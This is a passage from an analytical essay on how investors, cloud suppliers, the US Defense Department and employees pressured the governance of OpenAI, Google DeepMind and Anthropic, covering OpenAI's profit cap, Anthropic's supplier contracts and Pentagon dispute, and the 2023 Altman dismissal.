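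The nonprofit would give up its control and its claim to everything above the caps. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports that OpenAI planned to compensate it with a stake worth about $37.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the company's value at the time, and reported experts' fears that this was too little. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how successful one expects OpenAI to be. Suppose the caps added up to $500 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out that much, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $130 billion from the 26% stake it finally received. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.5 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion from its shares. So the exchange protects the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but the nonprofit loses the most money if AGI proves as lucrative as the founders had imagined,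 which is the case they designed the cap for.

The investors' side of the exchange was also hard to value. Microsoft had to approve the conversion, and its adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. Each estimate suited the bank's client, because a capped claim makes up a larger share of a company when the company is worth less.

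Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, objected that the plan left open how voting rights would be divided. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later described the proposal as a typical PBC beside an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

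In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI reversed part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI would still remove the cap on returns and adopt "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025).

### What the investors insisted on

The reversal gave investors uncapped shares but left the nonprofit in control, so it was an unplanned test of what they wanted. The Information reported that OpenAI maintained the new plan still met its commitment to investors such as Thrive and SoftBank. One investor called the plan the best outcome "given the parameters that exist right now".

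On December 26, 2025, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment to OpenAI, two months after OpenAI had completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still choosing the board. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that other investors contributed $11 billion, more than planned. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion under the same arrangement. These sums are far larger than anything it had raised before, and the investors who provided them do not elect the company's directors.

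This does not prove that investors were indifferent to control. SoftBank signed in March 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, and may have seen no need to ask for what it expected to get anyway. The investor who spoke of "parameters" seems to have been settling for less. The evidence suggests that investors would have preferred ordinary control but were not willing to give up the expected profits to get it, whereas they had negotiated penalties worth billions of dollars to secure uncapped returns.

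Financial motives are enough to explain why investors wanted an uncapped claim. Venture investors expect most of their bets to disappoint and a few to pay for the rest, and a cap limits the gains from those few. A cap of seven times the money invested at the October 2024 valuation would take effect at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, ignoring dilution, and by 2026 people were discussing a listing at around $1 trillion. A cap also makes a stake hard to sell. Someone who paid $900 million for a stake that could never return more than $1 billion could gain at most 11% and might lose everything. Since OpenAI had negotiated different caps with different investors, two stakes in the company could also have quite different prices. The securities SoftBank bought were meant to avoid these problems. Once OpenAI met the condition, they would become preferred shares, whose holders get their money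 back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. In a stock market listing, those shares would turn into common stock.

Investors coerced OpenAI in the everyday sense, since they controlled money it needed and set a penalty for refusing their terms. But a looser version of competitive isomorphism, in which leaders change the terms because they cannot raise enough on the old ones, explains the end of the cap at least as well. The main evidence for a distinct institutional pressure is the October 2024 condition that nonprofit control should end, and even that has a financial explanation. Less than a year earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, so investors had reason to fear that it might put their money at risk again.

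OpenAI's remark about "structural bespokeness" is the best hint that investors were concerned about more than limits on their profits. Investors and their lawyers know how to assess ordinary shares, but an unusual structure takes time to study and has to be defended to others, as Khosla found. Whether this is a matter of legitimacy or just extra work, it would count against an unusual structure even if the structure did not reduce anyone's profits. Nobody has shown how much this mattered to OpenAI's investors.

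### Whether OpenAI had to do it

OpenAI's argument that it needed the money is strong. Its October 2024 funding round alone raised 48 times as much as all its cash donations. It was then losing more than $5 billion a year on revenue of $3.6 billion, and by May 2025 Altman was writing that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter otherwise skeptical of the company, accepts that investors willing to put a mission before profit are scarce. A private startup cannot raise money from the general public and must rely on wealthy individuals and institutions, only some of whom will accept lower returns.

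As another reason, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good companies. This is a reasonable account of what the cap was for, since the founders had wanted to stop a few investors from owning most of the gains from a single overwhelming success. It is a weaker argument for removing the cap. If competition keeps any one company from making enormous profits, a high cap will rarely take effect, and investors lose little by accepting it. Competition strengthens the case for removal only because investors can take their money to a rival that has no cap.

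The critics' best reply is OpenAI's fundraising record under the cap. Microsoft alone invested about $13 billion in the capped company, more than the $10 billion OpenAI had once thought it would need to build AGI. In the October 2024 round, with the cap still in place, demand from investors was strong enough that OpenAI asked its backers not to invest in competing startups, The Peak reported. Under SoftBank's terms, keeping the cap would have reduced a $40 billion round by about $10 billion, a large loss that would still have left OpenAI with about $30 billion.

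None of this shows that the capped company could have raised $122 billion in 2026. The 2024 investors paid because OpenAI had promised to change, and those who accepted a reduced round in 2025 might have refused the next one. OpenAI might have offered them higher caps, as it had already done for Microsoft, but that would not have given them standard shares they could easily sell. The need for capital is probably enough to explain why OpenAI removed the cap, though perhaps not why it had to do so as early as 2025. The jury's verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 did not settle the question, because the defense had also argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

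The need for capital is a poor explanation for the other half of OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which was to end nonprofit control. OpenAI said investors needed conventional terms, but they stayed when it kept nonprofit control after all. Either OpenAI misjudged what they would accept or other people also wanted the change. Executives stood to gain from it. Reuters reported that the restructuring under discussion in 2024 would have given Altman shares. It would also have taken power from the nonprofit board, which had dismissed him.

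OpenAI did not necessarily resist every condition in its funding agreements. In 2021, while negotiating with Microsoft, Altman wrote that he wanted to make its team "a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms. OpenAI also negotiated and agreed to the deadlines of 2024 and 2025, which allowed it to tell regulators and Microsoft truthfully that delay would cost it billions.

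Scholars have proposed financing that would discourage founders from abandoning their company's mission. *Amoral Drift* describes "flexible low yield paper", a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces the existing owners' stakes. The October 2024 notes also converted into shares when OpenAI gave up its unusual structure, but that conversion was a reward for OpenAI, which faced a penalty if it kept the structure.

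## Owners, cloud suppliers and large customers

OpenAI's investors had to bargain for uncapped returns because a nonprofit controlled the company, whereas a parent company that owns all of a lab's shares would not have to. DeepMind, a London lab that set out to build artificial general intelligence several years before OpenAI existed, has had such a parent since 2014, and its founders spent years trying to limit the parent's power.

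### DeepMind and Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The board was supposed to oversee how Google used their technology, but Google never published the names of its members. Sellers can win such a condition fairly easily before a sale and then find it hard to enforce. Once Google held the shares, the founders could do little about a broken promise except sue their employer or leave.

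DeepMind kept seeking firmer protection against corporate control. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that its proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. According to Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by The Verge Today, the reasoning was that AI as powerful as the kind DeepMind was researching "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 for much the same reason.

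Google called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, Singh reports, an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, and most of its members would be Google executives, whose jobs depended on the company they were meant to restrain.

Google had an ordinary financial reason to refuse to spin out DeepMind. It was covering the lab's large losses, and a spin-out would have left it either paying for a lab it no longer controlled or giving up research it had already paid for. DeepMind's founders had little to offer Google in exchange for independence.

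In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier and Google was trying to catch up, so competition is a more likely cause of the merger than a wish to make DeepMind look like a normal corporate division.

DeepMind became still less separate from Google in August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and nobody else received it. Google said he was moving to a larger role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the rest of the company was partly absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Three engineers are a small sample, but their account is consistent with the merger and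 the failed talks.

DeepMind was an ordinary private company before Google bought it, and Google refused to grant it an unusual legal form. Google also made decisions about the lab's leadership and organization that an independent DeepMind would have made for itself. It is not publicly known whether Google ever overrode the lab on safety. Google's legal power as owner and its commercial interests are enough to explain what happened, so the theory of institutional isomorphism adds little here.

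### Suppliers that also own shares

Anthropic has no parent company, but it depends heavily on the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon and Google, which design AI chips and rent out computing power, both began investing in Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic got money and scarce hardware, while the suppliers got a stake in a fast-growing customer that would spend much of the money with them. Microsoft had a similar arrangement with OpenAI. In May 2026 Anthropic still described Amazon's cloud business as its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

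Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its Claude models through their clouds and develop competing models, as Rijo shows in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

Many of the terms became public when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The table draws on two reviews of the filings, Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The stakes after the listing come from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and the terms of loans from the chip company Broadcom come from Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

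| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Further money on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion by December 2030, subject to revenue targets and other conditions |
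| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Up to $42 billion in loans at 9% interest, usable only for rent on the equipment |

Anthropic must pay the minimums in its Amazon and Google contracts even if it uses less computing than expected. It can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Microsoft has a similar contract for at least $44.9 billion.

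Amazon and Google have no vote in return for their investments. They hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy but no vote except where the law requires one. (OpenAI also has a Class N share, but that one gives its Foundation control of the board.)

Class N stock probably lacks votes because of who holds it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" hold most of the stock, and a share generally converts to voting Class A stock when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A pension fund that bought Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon never had. Anthropic has an obvious motive to deny these partners votes, since they also compete with it. The partners also have a reason to accept the restriction, because competition authorities look harder at a large company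 that can influence a rival.

The contracts also limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. The limits therefore protect Anthropic very little, and may exist mainly for the investors' convenience. Amazon's stake after the listing was above 12%, either because Amazon waived the limit or because the contract measures ownership differently.

Competition authorities examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google when they were smaller. In September 2024 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority ended its inquiry into Amazon's investment without deciding whether Amazon had influence, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply. In November 2024 the authority concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in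 January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including both of Anthropic's. They found that such deals gave the cloud companies some rights of consultation and control, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own services. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. These findings predate the 2026 contracts, so they are weak evidence of how much influence the suppliers have now.

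### Leverage without votes

More suppliers became shareholders when Anthropic listed. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering, at $83 a share, and a private sale of stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists the private buyers as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid $26 billion in total and received only Class N shares. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and the other two make memory and chips for the industry.

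None of these companies can vote out a director, but they could still influence Anthropic through the conditions attached to their money, such as Google's revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months because of worrying test results and its revenue fell below the target, Google could defer its remaining $10 billion without voting on the decision or even objecting to it.

That threat is now fairly small. Google originally offered $20 billion on these terms, but about $10 billion of it became unconditional cash when Google bought stock at the listing. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales.

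The fixed bills matter more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. During the imagined six-month delay, Anthropic would still owe most of those bills but would have no income from the new model. It could afford one such delay, but its contracts have made caution more expensive, and that would be true even if every supplier approved of the decision.

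Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through the cloud companies. EconoTimes reports that sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier. A cloud company that gave its own models better placement or a lower price could hurt Anthropic without breaking any agreement to supply it with computing power.

Even so, a supplier would stand to lose a lot of money if it pushed Anthropic very hard. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon's convertible loans alone gave it a claim on shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon also equal about 19% of the order backlog that Amazon's cloud business had at the end of September. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip and can move work among them, so it does not depend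 on a single supplier. DiMaggio and Powell expected the most conformity among organizations that do.

SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX and the developer of the competing Grok models, may have more leverage over Anthropic than the shareholders do. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from it, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is close to what Anthropic spent each month on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Zinner found that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic would find it very difficult to replace so much computing in three months. SpaceXAI would lose the income, but it could use the chips for its own models.

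The suppliers have probably influenced one feature of Anthropic's legal form, the Class N stock, which restricts them. There is no public evidence that they have changed a particular decision. As Zinner points out, a supplier can hold contractual rights without having used them as pressure. But the suppliers' contracts reward fast growth, which could affect decisions about releases and hiring without anyone at Amazon or Google asking for it.

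### The Defense Department and the limits on Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic much more openly. Anthropic wanted military customers and had loosened its terms for national security work. But it kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

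In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, as MeriTalk reports, and on March 3 Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department had never before applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days.

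News reports about the lawsuits seem to contradict each other because Hegseth made two designations under different laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on military supply chains | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | The government was expected to appeal |
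| Section 4713, on federal purchasing in general | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. | Upheld, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 | On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. Her evidence included the fact that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that this was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

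The majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation. It said the department could reasonably treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk in themselves, because a model with too many limits might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replies in its petition that this reasoning gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By mid-October, Bot Mutiny had seen neither a government response nor a ruling on the petition. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the department can keep Claude out of its systems even though Anthropic won the other case.

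Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation just before the listing. But it had enough other customers to refuse, and its revenue still grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third. The listing went ahead at a price above the expected range.

The department did not change Anthropic's legal form or its two prohibitions. However, Anthropic had relaxed its other terms before the dispute began, probably influenced by the prospect of military work. That prospect seems to have affected the company's policies more than the threat of losing the department as a customer did.

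### Whether governance explains the refusal

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said it too had secured safety limits. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), business law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the companies' different responses partly to their structures.

Eldar and Ørberg call Anthropic a "socially oriented for-profit". Its business is supposed to carry out its mission directly, and its trust exists to supervise the business and takes none of the profit. If a contract conflicts with safe AI development, Anthropic can't justify it by the good the money will do elsewhere. They argue that OpenAI has become an "income-generating for-profit" since 2025. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of the company and has promised $25 billion for work such as health programs and disease research. OpenAI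 can therefore defend a military contract as a source of money for charity, much as a brewery owned by a foundation can defend selling more beer.

Eldar and Ørberg are right that OpenAI has a justification that Anthropic lacks, but their argument is much less convincing as an explanation of what happened in February 2026. They don't show that OpenAI's leaders used this justification, or that Anthropic's trustees or the directors those trustees had chosen took part in the refusal. Both companies are public benefit corporations whose boards have wide discretion, so either board could probably have defended either answer.

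The founders' beliefs may also explain both the structure and the refusal. People who leave OpenAI to start a more cautious company are likely both to set up a trust and to refuse to let their models run autonomous weapons. If so, the two would go together even if the trust had no effect. A conventional company can also turn down the Pentagon, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage after its employees protested.

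It is easier to defend the more modest claim that Anthropic's governance made the refusal harder for others to reverse. Hegseth's order against military contractors threatened Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the department and all had large sums at stake in Anthropic. If the order had taken full effect, they might have had to choose between the department and Anthropic. Shareholders in that position would have good reason to want a more accommodating board, but Amazon and Google held stock that did not let them vote for directors. They could have threatened to withhold computing or money instead, but nothing public suggests that they did.

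## Employees, pay and the recruiting market

Researchers at Anthropic and other AI companies can leave within weeks, whereas Anthropic's cloud suppliers are bound by contracts that last for years. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the board agreed to reinstate him within five days.

### Why AI companies pay in stock

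Most startups earn too little to pay scarce specialists entirely in cash, and banks seldom lend to businesses with such uncertain prospects. Startups therefore offer employees equity, a share in any future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes "superstakeholders". Like any shareholder, superstakeholders gain when the company becomes more valuable, but they can also cripple it by withdrawing their labor or computing power. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders while giving equity to employees and suppliers with more leverage than shareholders usually have.

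Equity also affects how much risk employees will accept. Someone who lives on a salary mainly needs the company to survive, while someone with a lot of stock may prefer a riskier strategy that could make the stock far more valuable.

Employees of a private company can't sell their stock on an exchange. They usually wait for the company to arrange a sale in which an outside investor buys their shares at a set price. OpenAI completed such a sale to Thrive Capital in February 2024, which valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth almost $2.8 million at the new one, ignoring dilution.

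Competition for very few people has driven pay up. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps only a few hundred people can build the most advanced systems at scale. Top pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Meta began offering some researchers more than $100 million for the first year alone in 2025. Its offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down at the time, according to Entrepreneur.

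OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and more stock than its competitors offered. It also shortened the time new employees must work before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep. At Anthropic that period is six months. Faster vesting helps a company recruit, but it also lets people leave sooner with their stock.

Anthropic advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers in late 2026, but its employees had much more in stock. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price in November, or about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires had $100 million or more, so the average overstates what a typical employee had. If the total includes the seven co-founders, whose fortunes Fore puts at about $19.9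 billion each, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Fore's later article, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (2026), gives the staff's total gain as $430 billion, and the two totals are too far apart for either to be exact.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Most of their wealth will therefore depend on the share price for some time. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its shares fell by 10%, an employee with $17.5 million of stock would lose $1.75 million on paper, which is at least two years' salary even at the top of the advertised range.

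Researchers at Google DeepMind receive stock in Google's parent company, whose price depends on much besides their own work, including advertising. A startup's stock can rise much faster. Some researchers have wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic, although neither man's motive is public. Axios found that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to choose their technical approach.

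### Five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

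On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI was then preparing a sale of employees' shares, which it completed in February. Outside investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

The board spent the weekend trying to decide what to do. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. OpenAI also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. According to Sutskever's testimony, as reported by Drew of The Information, Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. The Mendocino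 Voice reported from the 2026 trial that McCauley and other directors had meanwhile heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday, November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would form a new AI research team at Microsoft, according to Tech Monitor. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's other employees that it had jobs for them.

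The same day, employees published a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. By the end of Monday the count had reached 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati and Sutskever were among the first 505 to sign, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

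D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still refused to resign. Investors kept working for Altman's return, and Microsoft indicated that it would not oppose the move, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

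### What the board could do

OpenAI's board was legally entitled to dismiss Altman and keep Shear. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote the directors out, and the employees' letter had no legal force. Usually only a nonprofit's own directors or a state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties.

OpenAI could not operate without its researchers or Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. The directors' remaining option was to let OpenAI collapse, as Toner seems to have been willing to do. But Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, so they would probably have continued the same research inside an ordinary public company, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

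The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft had a weakness too. If they had all left, their OpenAI stock would have lost most of its value, and Microsoft would have had to absorb hundreds of people at short notice. Only Altman's return would preserve both their jobs and their equity. Nobody knows how many would have moved, but nearly all of them were threatening to when the directors had to decide.

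OpenAI's unusual structure may have made the revolt harder to foresee, but it did not cause it, since an ordinary company's directors could have faced the same revolt. *Amoral Drift* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the directors were too far removed from both daily work and the company's dependence on Microsoft to anticipate the reaction. Sutskever's testimony gives this some support. He said that he had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley before that autumn and that the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

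This was coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, because it came from people OpenAI depended on. It restored the chief executive and changed the board's members, but left the nonprofit in control.

### Money, loyalty or the board's silence

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. His dismissal threatened their chance to sell stock at nearly three times the previous year's valuation, and his return was the best hope of saving the sale. But signing the letter carried little risk once Microsoft had offered everyone a job and most colleagues had signed, so even people with little stock had no strong reason to refuse. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not say how much he thought it was worth, which makes his denial hard to assess.

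Many employees probably signed the letter demanding Altman's return out of loyalty to him, but not all of them signed for that reason. Sutskever and Murati signed it even though they had contributed most to the case against him. Sutskever had recommended dismissing him. Murati supplied much of the evidence and later testified that he had been "creating chaos", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No'". He may have signed mainly to save the organization.

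The board made the choice easier for employees by explaining so little. It told them Altman had not been candid but did not say what about, and OpenAI declined to answer questions about it. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, only "a pattern of behavior", according to Newsday. A pattern is harder to explain in a short statement than a single serious offense. The directors also had reason to be cautious about publishing their evidence, since some of it was secondhand. Sutskever admitted he had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the others involved.

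The evidence suggests that the employees had a great deal to lose and that the board gave them no reason to accept the loss. A fuller explanation from the board might have divided the employees and weakened their threat to leave, but it probably would not have persuaded most of them while investors were threatening to write their stock down to nothing.

According to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The two were not entirely separate, because Sutskever's memo accused Altman, among other things, of lying to Murati in connection with a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. But the board never told employees that a particular model was too dangerous to release, so the crisis is weak evidence of how they would respond if a board did.

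### When safety researchers leave

Researchers' freedom to leave has also sometimes worked in favor of caution. Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company given the technology's pace and risks, and then founded Anthropic. Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. Leike wrote that OpenAI had come to put new products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic.

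Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI dissolved her team and the Superalignment team in 2024. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission if nobody did that work, according to The Mendocino Voice.

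OpenAI used equity to discourage former employees from criticizing it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox also found documents that let OpenAI exclude former employees from its share sales, which would have left them with stock they could not easily sell.

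Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, although his signature was on company documents that granted such powers. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. The arrangement had depended on OpenAI being private. A listed company has much less of this power because former employees can sell their shares on an exchange without the company's help.

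Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left after four months, voluntarily giving up stock that would have vested two months later. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in their oversight. His resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than most criticism from former staff, because he gave up equity to leave. It also suggests that an unusual governance structure does not reassure everyone who cares about safety.

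### Whether Anthropic's mission attracts people

In 2025 Anthropic appeared to be winning the competition for staff. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described the competition as one-sided, based on a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire. The same report found that 80% of the employees Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 64% at Meta (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that many of his employees had turned down Meta's offers and that Anthropic had not matched them (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*).

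These figures are consistent with recruits valuing Anthropic's mission, but they don't show that the legal structure attracted anyone. A researcher might join because of the founders, the colleagues or the work, and know little about who elects the directors. Employees who turned down Meta in 2025 also kept stock that made many of them extremely rich in 2026. According to The Next Web, the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, so its success in recruiting is not clear evidence of idealism.

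A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that newer recruits come for the money. Anthropic tries to screen for this. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that one candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Anthropic also does not negotiate over pay, which may put off the people who care most about it.

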